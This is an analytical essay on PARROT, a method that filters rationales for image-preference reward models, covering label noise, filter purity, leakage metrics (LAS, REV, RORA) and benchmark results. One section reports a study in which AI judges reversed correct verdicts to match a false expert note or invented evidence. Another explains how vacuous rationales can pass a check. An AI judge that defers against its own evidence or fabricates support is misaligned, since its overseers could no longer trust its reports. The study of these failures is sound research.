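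In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) avoid a writer that sees the label, because it might invent a "spurious justification" for any label. They use the student's own distribution as $q$, which makes the KL term 0 and leaves only the first term to maximize. A writer that doesn't see the label can't reliably copy it into the text, and the objective heavily penalizes confident wrong guesses. An empty text still scores $\log 0.7$, so this choice doesn't guarantee that the text contains reasons either.

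The derivation justifies asking whether a rationale makes the label likely, and training the student on the rationale and the verdict together. It also gives a reason, which PARROT doesn't act on, to prefer rationales that the student could have written unaided. It doesn't show that the text contains reasons, or that any reasons it contains are true. The KL term offers some protection against an invented sunset, since a student that sees no sunset is unlikely to write about one, but enough invented sunsets in the training data would teach it to. The bound also cannot show that the rationale produced the verdict, although Wang and colleagues assume it did when they say that the rationale mediates the judgment.

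## Why the filter can remove wrong labels, and what has been measured

The derivation treats every recorded label as correct, so a persuasive rationale for a mistaken label raises the bound as much as one for a correct label. Preference data contain many mistaken labels. If PARROT's check discards those more often than correct ones, the student learns from cleaner data than people supplied. That would be a good practical reason to run the check, perhaps a better one than the bound.

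### How noisy the labels are

One way to test a label is to ask the same person the same question again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, ten people chose between pairs of replies to their own queries, then judged the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one reply much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

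These figures give a rough error rate. Suppose each person has a settled preference, and each session independently records the wrong one with probability $e$. The two sessions agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. This equals 68% when $e$ is 20%. The same calculation gives an error rate of about 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones. The sample is small, and people could answer "about the same" the second time, which counts as a change of mind and biases the estimate upward. Mistakes that a person makes in both sessions go undetected, which biases it downward.

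*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar contradictions in PRISM, the collection that supplied the example about the South African president. PRISM's users score each reply, and developers turn the scores into preference pairs. In 44 cases, the same person gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored a chatbot's routine answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases because the scores differed, so the cases don't show how often large contradictions occur. The share of similar pairs with a gap of at least 15 points is 20% in their main analysis and 55% in a robustness check with the same similarity threshold. The two figures probably differ because the counts treat different pairs as the same item.

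They also judged that 25 of the 44 cases involved content, such as greetings, on which nobody would have a real preference. Such content has no correct label to recover. Errors can also lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, a set of harmfulness ratings, the less consistent annotators rated requests about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent ones. Collecting more labels from the same kind of people would not cancel out this error.

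Wang and colleagues report no repeated judgments for their image pairs. The best judge in their tables, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, disagreed with the human label on 20 to 28% of benchmark pairs, but this figure includes both the model's mistakes and people's. The examples below use an error rate of 30%, which is probably high for a whole dataset but close to what the repeat test implies for slight preferences.

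### When filtering makes the labels cleaner

Let $e$ now be the share of wrong labels in the data. Let $a$ be the chance that a rationale passes the check when its label is correct, and $b$ the chance that it passes when its label is wrong. The check keeps a share $(1-e)a$ of all pairs with correct labels and a share $eb$ with wrong ones. The share of correct labels among the kept pairs, or purity, is therefore

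$$\text{purity} = \frac{(1-e)a}{(1-e)a + eb}$$

Before filtering, purity was $1-e$. The effect of the check is easier to see in the ratio of correct to wrong labels:

$$\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{wrong}} = \frac{1-e}{e} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

Filtering multiplies the original ratio by $a/b$, so purity rises only if $a$ exceeds $b$. The table shows three hypothetical cases for 1,000 pairs, of which 300 have wrong labels. In each case the check keeps about 72% of the pairs, as PARROT's did.

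| $a$ | $b$ | Correct labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Correct labels lost | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.18 | 665 | 54 | 35 | 92% |
| 0.80 | 0.53 | 560 | 159 | 140 | 78% |
| 0.72 | 0.72 | 504 | 216 | 196 | 70% |

The check removes more than four fifths of the wrong labels and hardly any correct ones in the top row, but in the bottom row it does no better than discarding 28% of the data at random.

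Wang and colleagues report neither $a$ nor $b$, and the overall pass rate is not enough to calculate them. With 30% wrong labels and 72% of pairs kept, purity could range from 58%, if every wrong label passed, to 97%, if every correct one did. The gain also depends on how many labels were wrong before filtering. With the pass rates in the middle row but only 10% wrong labels, purity would rise from 90% to 93%.

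The check could even make the data worse. Suppose people often choose the more colorful of two edits and regret it on a second look. A teacher that readily praises color would write convincing rationales for those wrong labels but weaker ones for correct labels that depend on a small fault in a shadow, so wrong labels would pass more often than correct ones.

### What separates correct labels from wrong ones

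In the desk photograph example, a person who meant to choose B might tap A by mistake. The teacher's prompt would then contain a hint in favor of A, the edit that removed the notebook. The teacher may still mention the missing notebook and argue for B, in which case the judge answers B and the check discards the pair because the answer doesn't match the label. The teacher may also write something vague because there is little to say for A. If the judge then returns a tie, the check discards the pair as well. With the correct label in the prompt, the teacher would have written about the notebook, and the rationale would have passed.

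Both of these useful failures require the teacher to correctly identify the better edit. But the teacher resisted mostly in close cases, where its own judgment is not very reliable, so its resistance may be only weak evidence of whether the label is correct.

A simple model makes the dependence on the teacher's own view explicit. Let $t$ be the chance that the teacher would pick the better picture without a hint. Suppose its rationale passes with probability $m$ when the label matches its own pick, and with probability $d$ when the label conflicts with it. If the teacher's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators' mistakes, a correct label matches the teacher's pick with probability $t$ and a wrong label matches it with probability $1-t$. This gives

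$$a = tm + (1-t)d, \qquad b = (1-t)m + td$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$a - b = (2t-1)(m-d)$$

The gap disappears if the teacher is no more accurate than a coin toss, or if its rationales pass as often for labels it would not have chosen as for labels it would have. A very high pass rate is therefore not enough to show that the check works, because a teacher that could write a convincing case for any label would pass nearly every time, and the check would remove almost nothing.

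A rough estimate assumes that $t$ is 70%, which is within the range of the teacher's benchmark agreement with people, and that 95% of rationales pass when the teacher agrees with the label. If 30% of labels are wrong, the observed pass rate of 72% implies that about 40% of rationales pass when the teacher disagrees. This makes $a$ about 0.79 and $b$ about 0.57, for a purity of 76%, close to the middle row of the table. The inputs are guesses, so the result only indicates what is plausible.

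The top row looks optimistic for this teacher. The teacher would have to pick the better picture unaided at least 81% of the time, even if it accepted every correct hint and was never misled by a wrong one. Its real accuracy may be higher than its 64 to 76% agreement with benchmark labels, since some of those labels must be wrong. But its mistakes are probably concentrated in the same close pairs that people get wrong, which would let more wrong labels through than the model predicts.

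### Teachers that defer to the label

A capable teacher may see that a label is wrong and defend it anyway. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of deference in AI judges in *Grounded but Not Immune*. The judges decided whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as moving the contents of a database, and could use tools to inspect the result. Each judge assessed each item three times without an outside opinion, then three more times with a note claiming that a domain expert had already reached the opposite conclusion.

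A false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived but still gave the agent a failing verdict. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10% of correct verdicts.

Brown and colleagues used a panel of three models, one of which was also among the judges they tested, to classify what went wrong. In 67 to 75% of the harmful changes by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated properly, reached the correct conclusion in its own words and then reversed it to match the note. The two open-weight judges more often invented evidence or stopped investigating too early.

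These differences matter for PARROT because its judge sees only the rationale. If the teacher describes the missing notebook accurately and then declares A the winner, the rationale contradicts itself and the judge may well answer B. Invented evidence is harder to catch, because the teacher can make up a fault in B and argue consistently for A. PARROT's teacher is also an open-weight model, but Brown and colleagues did not test it.

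The wording of the hint probably matters too. One of the Claude judges moved much further in response to an asserted conclusion than to a request to check one, and further still when the wording was confident. PARROT's hint is an unqualified assertion of a human preference. Its teacher is also asked to compare and explain, whereas the judges in the experiment were explicitly told to investigate before giving a verdict. PARROT's teacher may therefore defer to the hint more than those judges did, although Wang and colleagues' examples of ignored labels show that it doesn't always defer.

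In PARROT, telling the teacher to distrust the hint would probably block more wrong labels but also lose more correct ones. Brown and colleagues added one line telling a judge to reach its own conclusion from the evidence. The share of correct verdicts that a false note overturned fell from 18% to 5%, but the share of wrong verdicts that a true note corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%.

### Why not just ask a judge?

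A developer could skip the hint at this stage. The judge would see the request and both pictures and give its own verdict, and the developer would keep the pair if the verdict matched the label. The teacher could then write rationales only for the kept pairs.

Suppose again that the judge and the annotators are each wrong on 30% of pairs, independently of each other. Out of 1,000 pairs, the judge agrees with 490 correct labels and 90 wrong ones. The developer keeps these 580 pairs, 84% of which are correctly labeled. Under the rough estimate above, PARROT's check keeps about 720 pairs, 76% of which are correctly labeled. It keeps about 60 more correct labels than the judge does, but also about 80 more wrong ones.

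PARROT has lower purity in this example because of how it treats the remaining 420 pairs, where the judge and the label disagree. The label is right in 210 of them and the judge is right in the other 210. If the hint leads the teacher to agree with the label equally often in both groups, PARROT keeps as many wrong labels as correct ones from these pairs.

The hint is worth adding if it helps more when it is right than when it is wrong. A hint favoring B might lead the teacher to compare the two desks again and notice the notebook, but a teacher given a hint favoring A would have nothing real to find. Brown and colleagues' figures offer some support for this, since true notes corrected 30% of one judge's wrong verdicts while false notes overturned 18% of its correct ones. Applied to the 420 disputed pairs, those rates would recover 63 correct labels and admit 38 wrong ones. However, only about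 a third of the helpful changes came from a better investigation.

Simple uses of a judge can be strong competitors. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a 125-million-parameter language model labeled pairs of chatbot replies, and a 1.3-billion-parameter model learned from those labels. The larger model scored 66.7% on the study's accuracy measure, compared with 65.7% after learning from human labels. It scored 70.0% when it learned only from the 30% of pairs on which the small model was most confident. This method replaces human labels instead of checking them, and the data are text, so the results don't show what would happen with PARROT's pictures. The results do suggest that a judge's confidence is useful, and PARROT's check reduces it to a pass or a fail.

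### Correct labels that the teacher cannot explain

Both methods discard correct labels when the model doesn't understand the preference. For example, someone might choose a picture because the garment in it is right for a particular ceremony. A teacher model that doesn't know the ceremony could describe only the lighting and composition, which might favor the other picture. The check would then discard a correct label that the teacher could have learned from. As this happens across a dataset, the kept labels drift toward preferences that the teacher already shares or can at least put into words.

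Wang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that the teacher may have blind spots in culturally specific taste, detailed physics and specialized technical content, and that the student would inherit them. They discuss this as a limit on the rationales, but with the check, the blind spots would also affect which human labels are kept.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) keeps the data that an agreement filter would throw away. The researchers wanted reward models that reflect the preferences of people in particular countries, and used PRISM data from seven of them, including Chile, Israel and New Zealand. They score each pair with a general reward model and discard the pairs on which it agrees with the person. They regard the remaining third to half of the data as showing what is distinctive about the country.

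Oh and colleagues' results suggest that these disagreements contain both real preferences and errors. Before further training, one of their general models predicted 58.6% of people's choices on average across the seven countries. Training on all the local data raised this to 62.1%. Training only on the disagreements lowered it to 46.9%, which is worse than guessing, presumably because the model learned to contradict its earlier judgments in general. Training on the same disagreements but giving less weight to the strongest ones raised it to 62.7%. If the disagreements were all mistakes, training on them would hardly have improved the general model by four points. But Oh and colleagues warn that some of the strong disagreements may be annotator error.

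A disagreement can also be informative without being correct. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) combined the verdicts of many AI judges on pairs with known answers, and compared using all the judges with using only the most accurate. Li used part of the data to learn how much to trust each judge. On RewardBench 2, a set of difficult comparisons, the average log penalty on the combined predictions was 0.006 with all 174 judges and 0.013 with the best five. A judge that is reliably wrong is useful once its errors are known, because its vote can be counted in reverse. Without this adjustment, dropping weak judges sometimes improved accuracy. PARROT has no comparable step, so a pair on which the teacher and the label conflict is either kept at full weight or removed.

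### PARROT's results

Wang and colleagues tested the finished student on five sets of human comparisons. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model picked the same picture as people. MMRB2 stands for Multimodal RewardBench 2. In plain distillation, the same 8-billion-parameter model learned from the teacher's judgments with the same amount of data but without the PARROT procedure.

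| | MMRB2, text-to-image | MMRB2, editing | EditReward-Bench | GenAI-Bench, text-to-image | GenAI-Bench, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 133 | 1,700 | 900 |
| Untrained 8B model | 59.4 | 61.7 | 51.9 | 55.1 | 50.1 |
| Plain distillation | 57.4 | 65.6 | 56.8 | 59.3 | 62.8 |
| Teacher (32B) | 64.1 | 67.3 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 76.3 |
| PARROT student | 64.2 | 70.3 | 66.2 | 69.8 | 80.1 |

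The PARROT student beat plain distillation on every benchmark, by margins from 4.7 points on MMRB2 editing to 17.3 points on GenAI-Bench editing. It also matched or beat its much larger teacher, though its lead was sometimes small, at 0.1 points (one pair in 1,000) on MMRB2 text-to-image and fewer than three pairs on EditReward-Bench.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the structured rationalization process produced the gains over plain distillation. Their comparison shows that the whole procedure works better than copying the teacher, but it doesn't isolate the filter's effect. The plain-distillation student learned the teacher's own judgments, while the PARROT student learned verdicts that match tens of thousands of human labels. Those labels could account for most of the difference, and are also the most likely reason the student outperformed its teacher. A student trained on all 80,000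 anchored rationales without the filter might have scored just as well.

The results also don't include the same 8B model trained on the same labels without rationales. The nearest comparison is EditReward-7B, a model that outputs only a number. It scored 67.2% on MMRB2 editing and 65.7% on GenAI-Bench editing, below the PARROT student on both. But its training used about 200,000 pairs and started from a different model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rationales.

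The second set of results comes from training image generators. RationalRewards scores each generated picture, and the reward is the average of the applicable aspect scores, so the wording of the critique affects the generator only through those scores. Wang and colleagues compared this reward with MultiReward, which outputs a score without reasoning, and with scores from the untrained 32B teacher. The table shows overall results on UniGenBench++, a test of how well generators follow requests.

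| Generator | Before training | MultiReward | 32B teacher as judge | RationalRewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 60.97 | 60.12 | 66.53 | 70.34 |
| SD-3.5-Medium | 60.71 | 62.55 | 66.71 | 70.56 |
| Qwen-Image | 78.36 | 75.61 | 80.17 | 82.60 |

Wang and colleagues give 62.55 and 66.71 in their text as the comparison scores for FLUX.1-dev, but their table lists these as the scores for SD-3.5-Medium. Compared with the correct scores, MultiReward made FLUX.1-dev slightly worse, not better.

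RationalRewards gave the best overall score for all three generators, though not in every category. It lowered SD-3.5-Medium's text-rendering score from 15.2 to 10.1, while MultiReward raised it to 21.8. For image editing, RationalRewards raised FLUX.1 Kontext's score on ImgEdit-Bench from 3.52 to 3.84, compared with 3.67 when the 32B teacher's scores were used as the reward. It raised Qwen-Image-Edit's score from 4.27 to 4.38, while both other rewards lowered it to 4.25.

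The 8B model gives a better reward than its 32B teacher, which is somewhat surprising. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because its scores are more stable. In their account, an untrained judge may give two similar pictures quite different scores on different occasions, and this noise disrupts the generator's training. If they are right, part of the benefit comes from the single-image examples, which taught the student to score one picture at a time and had no consistency check of their own.

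When RationalRewards scores any aspect of a picture below 3, it can also use its critique to rewrite the user's request and address the fault. The generator then tries again. This raised FLUX.1 Kontext's score on ImgEdit-Bench to 4.01 and Qwen-Image-Edit's to 4.43, both higher than after training with RationalRewards. On PICA-Bench, a test of physically realistic edits, rewriting the request after a critique raised FLUX.1 Kontext's score from 41.1 to 48.1, while rewriting it before seeing any picture raised the score to 45.3. Seeing the picture seems to help, but Wang and colleagues concede that the longer request might provide context that would help any generator. They did not repeat the test with a student trained on unfiltered rationales.

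### The experiment that is missing

To measure what the filter adds, a developer would keep the teacher, the student and the training settings fixed and change only the training pairs. At least three sets are necessary:

- all 80,000 pairs with their anchored rationales
- the 57,600 or so pairs that passed the check
- a random selection of the same size from the 80,000

If the filtered set produces a better student than the random one, the choice of pairs is helping. Comparing the filtered set with the full one shows whether to discard anything at all, since cleaner labels have to make up for 22,400 lost pairs. A fourth set, chosen by the teacher's unaided agreement with the label and cut to the same size, would show whether filtering by rationale works better than filtering by a plain verdict. Each set needs several training runs, because chance alone could produce a difference of a point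 or two.

A simpler test would measure $a$ and $b$ directly, without training a student. The developer would collect pairs on which several people agree, then run each pair through the teacher and the check twice, once with the agreed label and once with the label flipped. The pass rate would estimate $a$ for the agreed labels and $b$ for the flipped ones. With 1,000 pairs, each estimate would be accurate to about three percentage points. The developer would also learn how often the teacher can argue successfully for both sides of the same pair.

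Flipped labels are probably easier to catch than natural mistakes. People rarely disagree about an edit that ruins a photograph, so a flipped label on such a pair would be obvious to the teacher. The repeat test with slight preferences suggests that natural mistakes are more common in close pairs. The test should therefore include close pairs with many votes and use the dissenting votes as examples of natural mistakes. Wang and colleagues have released their code, data and models, so another group could run both experiments.

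Cleaner labels may not automatically produce a better model. Li's improvements came from benchmarks with known answers, and an appendix to that paper reports null results on preference data. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests, but they call it an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model.

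*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) reports gains over standard training methods, using datasets in which several people judged each pair. Its method estimates how reliable each person is from the pattern of agreement, infers the most likely preference and gives contested pairs less weight. An evenly split pair gets half the maximum weight, while a unanimous one can get almost all of it. The method can identify a doubtful label because other people judged the same pair. PARROT has one recorded preference per pair, and its only other evidence about that preference is how well a model can argue for it.

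## How a rationale can pass without giving reasons

A rationale that contains no reasons can still pass if the judge recovers the right label. The rationale may state the verdict, which the judge then copies. If the judge also sees the pictures, it may work out the verdict from them and ignore the rationale. The probability bound behind the check doesn't prevent bare verdicts, because it is as high for them as for a sensible mixture of reasons.

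Researchers call it label leakage when a rationale states the label or an equivalent. "B is the better edit" leaks the label and is vacuous, meaning it restates the label without adding a reason. "B is better because A removes the notebook" also leaks the label, but it includes a reason.

Some developers deliberately have the answer included in the rationale. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) uses a prompt that tells the writer to end each rationale with its answer, then discards rationales whose answer differs from the label. The researchers also rewrite by hand any passages with phrases such as "supports the given label", which reveal that the writer already knew the answer. About 50 rationales in 10,000 needed this. The rewriting hides where the answer came from, but every remaining rationale still states it, so a judge could recover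 the label from the last sentence alone.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase and colleagues designed a score that accounts for both shortcuts. It builds on simulatability, or how well an observer can predict a model's output with the help of an explanation. Their observer is a small language model, T5-Base, trained to predict the outputs of the model whose explanations they are testing. During training they randomly hide the input or the explanation, so the observer learns to predict from either one alone as well as from both.

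For each explanation $z_i$ of an output $\hat y_i$ on an input $x_i$, the observer makes three predictions. Let $\mathbb{I}[\hat y_i \mid x_i, z_i]$ equal 1 if it predicts the output correctly from the input and the explanation, and 0 if it does not. Let $\mathbb{I}[\hat y_i \mid x_i]$ be the same for the input alone, and $k_i = \mathbb{I}[\hat y_i \mid z_i]$ for the explanation alone. Hase and colleagues call an explanation leaking if $k_i = 1$. They then calculate the average gain from adding the explanation, separately for the $n_1$ leaking and the $n_0$ non-leaking explanations:

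$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i:\,k_i = k} \Big( \mathbb{I}[\hat y_i \mid x_i, z_i] - \mathbb{I}[\hat y_i \mid x_i] \Big)$$

The leakage-adjusted simulatability score, LAS, is the plain average of the two gains:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1)$$

Subtracting the prediction from the input alone means that an explanation earns nothing if the observer already knew the answer. Giving the two groups equal weight stops the leaking explanations from dominating the score when they are the majority. Here is an invented example with 1,000 explanations:

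| | Leaking | Non-leaking | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct from the input alone | 810 | 70 | 880 |
| Correct from input and explanation | 900 | 60 | 960 |
| Gain | +10 points | −10 points | +8 points |

The explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 88% to 96%, but the whole gain comes from explanations that give away the answer. The others mislead the observer, so LAS is 0.

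PARROT's check uses almost the same test as the leakage indicator, but for the opposite purpose. Hase and colleagues mark an explanation as leaking if the observer can predict the output from the explanation alone. Wang and colleagues accept a rationale if the judge can name the label from the rationale without the pictures. PARROT's judge is also given the user's instruction and has to recover a human choice instead of a model's output, but the conditions otherwise match. Every rationale that passes therefore counts as leaking under LAS. The LAS score can't be computed for the filtered data because there are no non-leaking rationales ($n_0$ is zero), so a developer who wanted the score would have to save the discarded rationales.

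The next table gives results for three kinds of explanation on CommonsenseQA and on SNLI, a natural language inference dataset. "Answer, then explain" is a single model that learns to do both. "One per answer" is a system that writes an explanation for every possible answer before choosing among them.

| Explanations | CommonsenseQA: observer accuracy | CommonsenseQA: LAS | SNLI: observer accuracy | SNLI: LAS |
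|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 90.11% | 14.73 | 98.36% | 4.31 |
| Answer, then explain | 92.31% | −1.31 | 99.97% | 4.34 |
| One per answer | 88.53% | 10.32 | 99.84% | 6.74 |

On SNLI, the answer-then-explain model's explanations let the observer predict 99.97% of its outputs, but the adjusted score is only 4.34. Human explanations score no better, so the low figure mostly reflects how little an explanation can help on this dataset. The difference is clearer on CommonsenseQA, where the same kind of model gave the observer higher accuracy than human explanations did, but its adjusted score was about 16 points lower. When Hase and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other random seeds, the model scored 0.32 and 6.33, while human explanations stayed around 15 or 16.

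LAS becomes imprecise when nearly all explanations leak, because the few that don't then account for half of the score. The 95% confidence interval for the 4.34 score extends about four points in each direction. On SNLI's development data, the interval for the same model extends more than eight points in each direction.

### Leakage does not make an explanation bad

By the observer's estimate, human explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time in CoS-E, a set of explanations for CommonsenseQA, and about 97% of the time in e-SNLI. Hase and colleagues write that they "do not think label leakage means an explanation is bad", and that what matters is its other content. This seems right, since a listener can usually tell what someone prefers from a good explanation of the preference. A developer who discarded every leaking rationale would lose the notebook rationale along with the bare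 verdicts.

Explanations written with an answer in view also got higher adjusted scores than explanations written from the input alone, in both system designs and on both datasets. Leakage is therefore a poor reason to give up anchored rationales altogether.

Hase and colleagues also tried to train the leakage away. They rewarded explanations that helped the observer when it had the input too, and penalized explanations that were enough by themselves. With a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the quantity to increase was

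$$\alpha \log p(\hat y \mid x, z) - (1-\alpha) \log p(\hat y \mid z)$$

where $p$ is the observer's probability. For the answer-then-explain model on CommonsenseQA, the share of leaking explanations fell from 85.58% to 75.21%, and LAS rose from −1.31 to 3.08. But that rise was within the margin of error. Of the four combinations of model and dataset they tried with this training method, three improved and only one did so significantly. A second method, based on reinforcement learning, was unstable. So the penalty reduced leakage without reliably producing more informative explanations. In PARROT it would also work directly against the filter, which requires a high $p(\hat y \mid z)$.

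Human ratings don't solve the problem either. Hase and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate explanations from 1 to 5 and to give low ratings to any that only repeated the answer. The best predictor of a rating was still whether the observer could guess the answer from the explanation alone. Some correlation is expected because good explanations tend to leak the answer, but the scores adjusted for this leakage barely correlated with the ratings.

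The adjustment can also miss vacuous explanations. In one SNLI example, the first sentence describes a clergyman putting a black substance on another man's forehead, and the second says that the men are at church. The correct label is "neutral", because the first sentence neither implies the second nor rules it out. The human explanation, "You can not infer they are at church", just restates that label. Yet it gets the highest possible score for a single example, because the observer was wrong without it and right with it. LAS separates explanations that leak the label from those that don't, but it doesn't separate leaking explanations that give a reason from those that only restate the answer.

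### Measuring what a rationale adds to a bare verdict

A more direct approach is to compare each rationale with a vacuous one. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, build the vacuous rationale automatically by combining the question and the answer into a statement. For the question of where to keep personal mushrooms fresh, with the answer "refrigerator", it is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They then fine-tune two models to predict the answer. One model, $g'$, reads only the vacuous statement $b$. The other, $g$, reads the statement and the rationale $r$. The score is the difference in log probability:

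$$\text{REV} = \log g[r, b](y) - \log g'[b](y)$$

Suppose the model that reads only the statement gives the answer a probability of 0.80. If a rationale about cold slowing decay raises the probability to 0.95, REV is about 0.17. If the rationale only repeats the statement, the probability stays at 0.80 and REV is 0. If the rationale supports another answer and lowers the probability to 0.40, REV is about −0.69.

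On ECQA, a collection of longer human explanations for CommonsenseQA, Chen and colleagues found that vacuous statements scored low on REV but quite high on LAS. They also asked people how much information rationales from four sources added. People's ranking of the sources matched the REV ranking, while the LAS ranking reversed two of them.

REV depends on the vacuous statement leaving some doubt about the answer. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, point out that a rationale can add nothing if the statement already determines the answer. This may partly explain why human explanations in Chen and colleagues' results scored 0.79 on ECQA but only 0.08 on e-SNLI. Chen and colleagues attribute this to explanations that follow a template such as "A implies B", but their vacuous statements for SNLI have the same form. One reads "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach",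 where the word "indicates" alone nearly determines the label.

The problem would be worse for preference pairs, because the vacuous statement would be something like "B is the better edit", which gives the label outright. A model trained to predict labels from such statements would assign the label a probability close to 1 from the statement alone, so the notebook rationale and an empty text would both score about 0. REV in its published form is probably unusable for PARROT.

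Jiang and colleagues take a different route and try to make the evaluating model ignore the parts of a rationale that leak. Their method, RORA, has three steps:

1. A small, simple model learns to predict the label from the rationales alone. Because it is too simple to follow an argument, it relies on giveaway words. Jiang and colleagues measure how much each word contributes to its predictions across the dataset and flag the words above a threshold.
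2. Another model rewrites the flagged words once for each possible label. "The answer is True" then also appears as "The answer is False", although the correct label is still True. Words that have little to do with the label mostly come back unchanged.
3. The evaluating model trains on all the versions together, with a penalty that favors rules working equally well on every version. Giveaway words now point to the wrong label as readily as the right one, so the model learns to disregard them.

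The RORA score is the gain in log probability when this model reads the question and the rationale, compared with a baseline model that reads only the question. REV's baseline uses a statement of the answer instead.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts. For the question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human-written reasons are that he is a person, that horses are bigger than people and that people can ride horses. They compared such reasons with texts that only revealed the answer. The scores below use different scales, so only the order within a column matters.

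| Rationale | RORA | Same gain without the three steps | REV | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 0.115 | 0.121 | −0.038 | 0.024 |
| Reasons plus "The answer is True" | 0.119 | 0.673 | 0.145 | undefined |
| Question and answer as a statement | 0.043 | 0.505 | −0.005 | 0.131 |
| "The answer is True" | 0.038 | 0.673 | 0.147 | undefined |

Only RORA scores both texts with reasons higher than both texts without them. Adding a stated answer to the reasons hardly changes the RORA score, as it should. Without the three steps, the bare answer scores 0.673, close to the maximum of $\log 2$ (0.693) for a question whose two answers are equally likely before the text is read. LAS is undefined in two rows because every rationale leaked, a situation PARROT's filter is designed to create.

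RORA's scores also matched people's judgments of individual rationales more closely, with a modest correlation of 0.36 compared with 0.05 for REV. The scores depend on RORA's settings, and with a very strong penalty the model unlearns the reasons as well and all the scores fall toward 0. In preference pairs, the letters A and B appear in the reasons ("A removes the notebook") as well as in the verdicts ("A is worse"), so RORA, which flags individual words, would probably need changes to separate the two. Neither REV nor RORA tests whether a rationale is true.

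### When the judge does not need the rationale

The pass rate doesn't show whether the judge ignored the rationale. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) studied a related problem. Language models simulated text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's occupation from a short biography. The simulator could read 20 texts with the classifier's answers, with or without explanations, and then predicted the classifier's answers on 20 new texts.

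The classifier had misclassified half of the texts. A simulator that always gave the true answer would therefore score 0.5, and any higher score requires predicting some of the classifier's mistakes. Even so, simulators that had seen no explanations or classifier answers, only a description of the task and the class names, scored above 0.7 on several datasets, which requires matching at least 40% of the mistakes. Presumably the same texts misled both models.

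Adding explanations made little difference to the predictions. Poché and colleagues tested important words, written rationales and "concepts", groups of words meant to describe what the classifier had learned. Three of the four simulators showed small gains, and the fourth showed the reverse pattern. In one comparison, a method explained the class "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed words such as "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against it. The first explanation seems far more helpful, but both methods had the same average score of 0.712 on that group of occupations.

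Poché and colleagues suggest that the simulators mostly solve the classification task themselves, but note that this doesn't prove the explanations went unused. The gains were clearer on emotion labels that are hard to tell apart. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might behave differently.

One remedy is to hide the class names, so that the simulator must predict "Class_0" or "Class_1" and cannot rely on prior knowledge. But this brought back the other shortcut, in which the explanation gives away the label. Poché and colleagues added a baseline that explained each class only by its name, so its explanation of Class_0 was "surgeon". When the class names were hidden, this baseline beat every other concept method they tested, even though it reveals nothing about how the classifier works.

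Leakage is harder if the observer never sees the explanation of the item it has to predict. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) tests explanations this way. A language model answers yes-or-no questions about invented situations, and the questions have no objectively correct answer. GPT-4 then predicts the model's answer to a new question after seeing its answers and explanations for ten similar ones. GPT-4 could use explanations when Mills and colleagues gave it true ones. But none of the explanation methods they tested, including written rationales, improved its predictions on average compared with no explanations.

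PARROT's nearest equivalent is the test of the finished student, which trains on rationales for some pairs and then judges others. A developer could check whether the reasons helped by training a second student on the same pairs and labels, but with rationales that give no reasons. If the second student judged new pictures just as well, the reasons would have added nothing to the first student's accuracy.

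If PARROT's check had included the pictures, as its formula suggests, the 72% pass rate alone could not show that the judge used the rationales, because the same model agrees with people about that often without a rationale. The printed prompt omits the pictures, so the judge cannot base its verdict on them, but it must then rely entirely on the text, including any verdict the text contains.

### Winners and scores in PARROT's rationales

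The format of PARROT's rationales reveals much of the verdict. The judge receives the scores and the winner for each aspect, so it could answer by comparing the numbers without using any of the justifications.

The three invented rationales for the desk photograph show how easily this could happen. In the notebook rationale, A's scores average 3.27 and B's average 3.63. In the shadow rationale, the averages are 3.83 for A and 3.37 for B, and in the vague one both are 3.5. Choosing the higher average gives B, A and a tie, the same answers the judge gave in the example. The six scores in each rationale are therefore enough to reproduce its result, although the winner lines are less decisive in the notebook rationale, where each picture wins one aspect.

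A rationale could pass with no content beyond its scores. For every aspect that applies, the teacher could write "B handles this aspect better than A", score A at 3.2 and B at 3.6, and name B as the winner, then conclude that B is the better edit overall. This rationale would not mention a mug, glass or notebook, and it would fit any pair in the dataset labeled B. The judge would still almost certainly recover the label from it.

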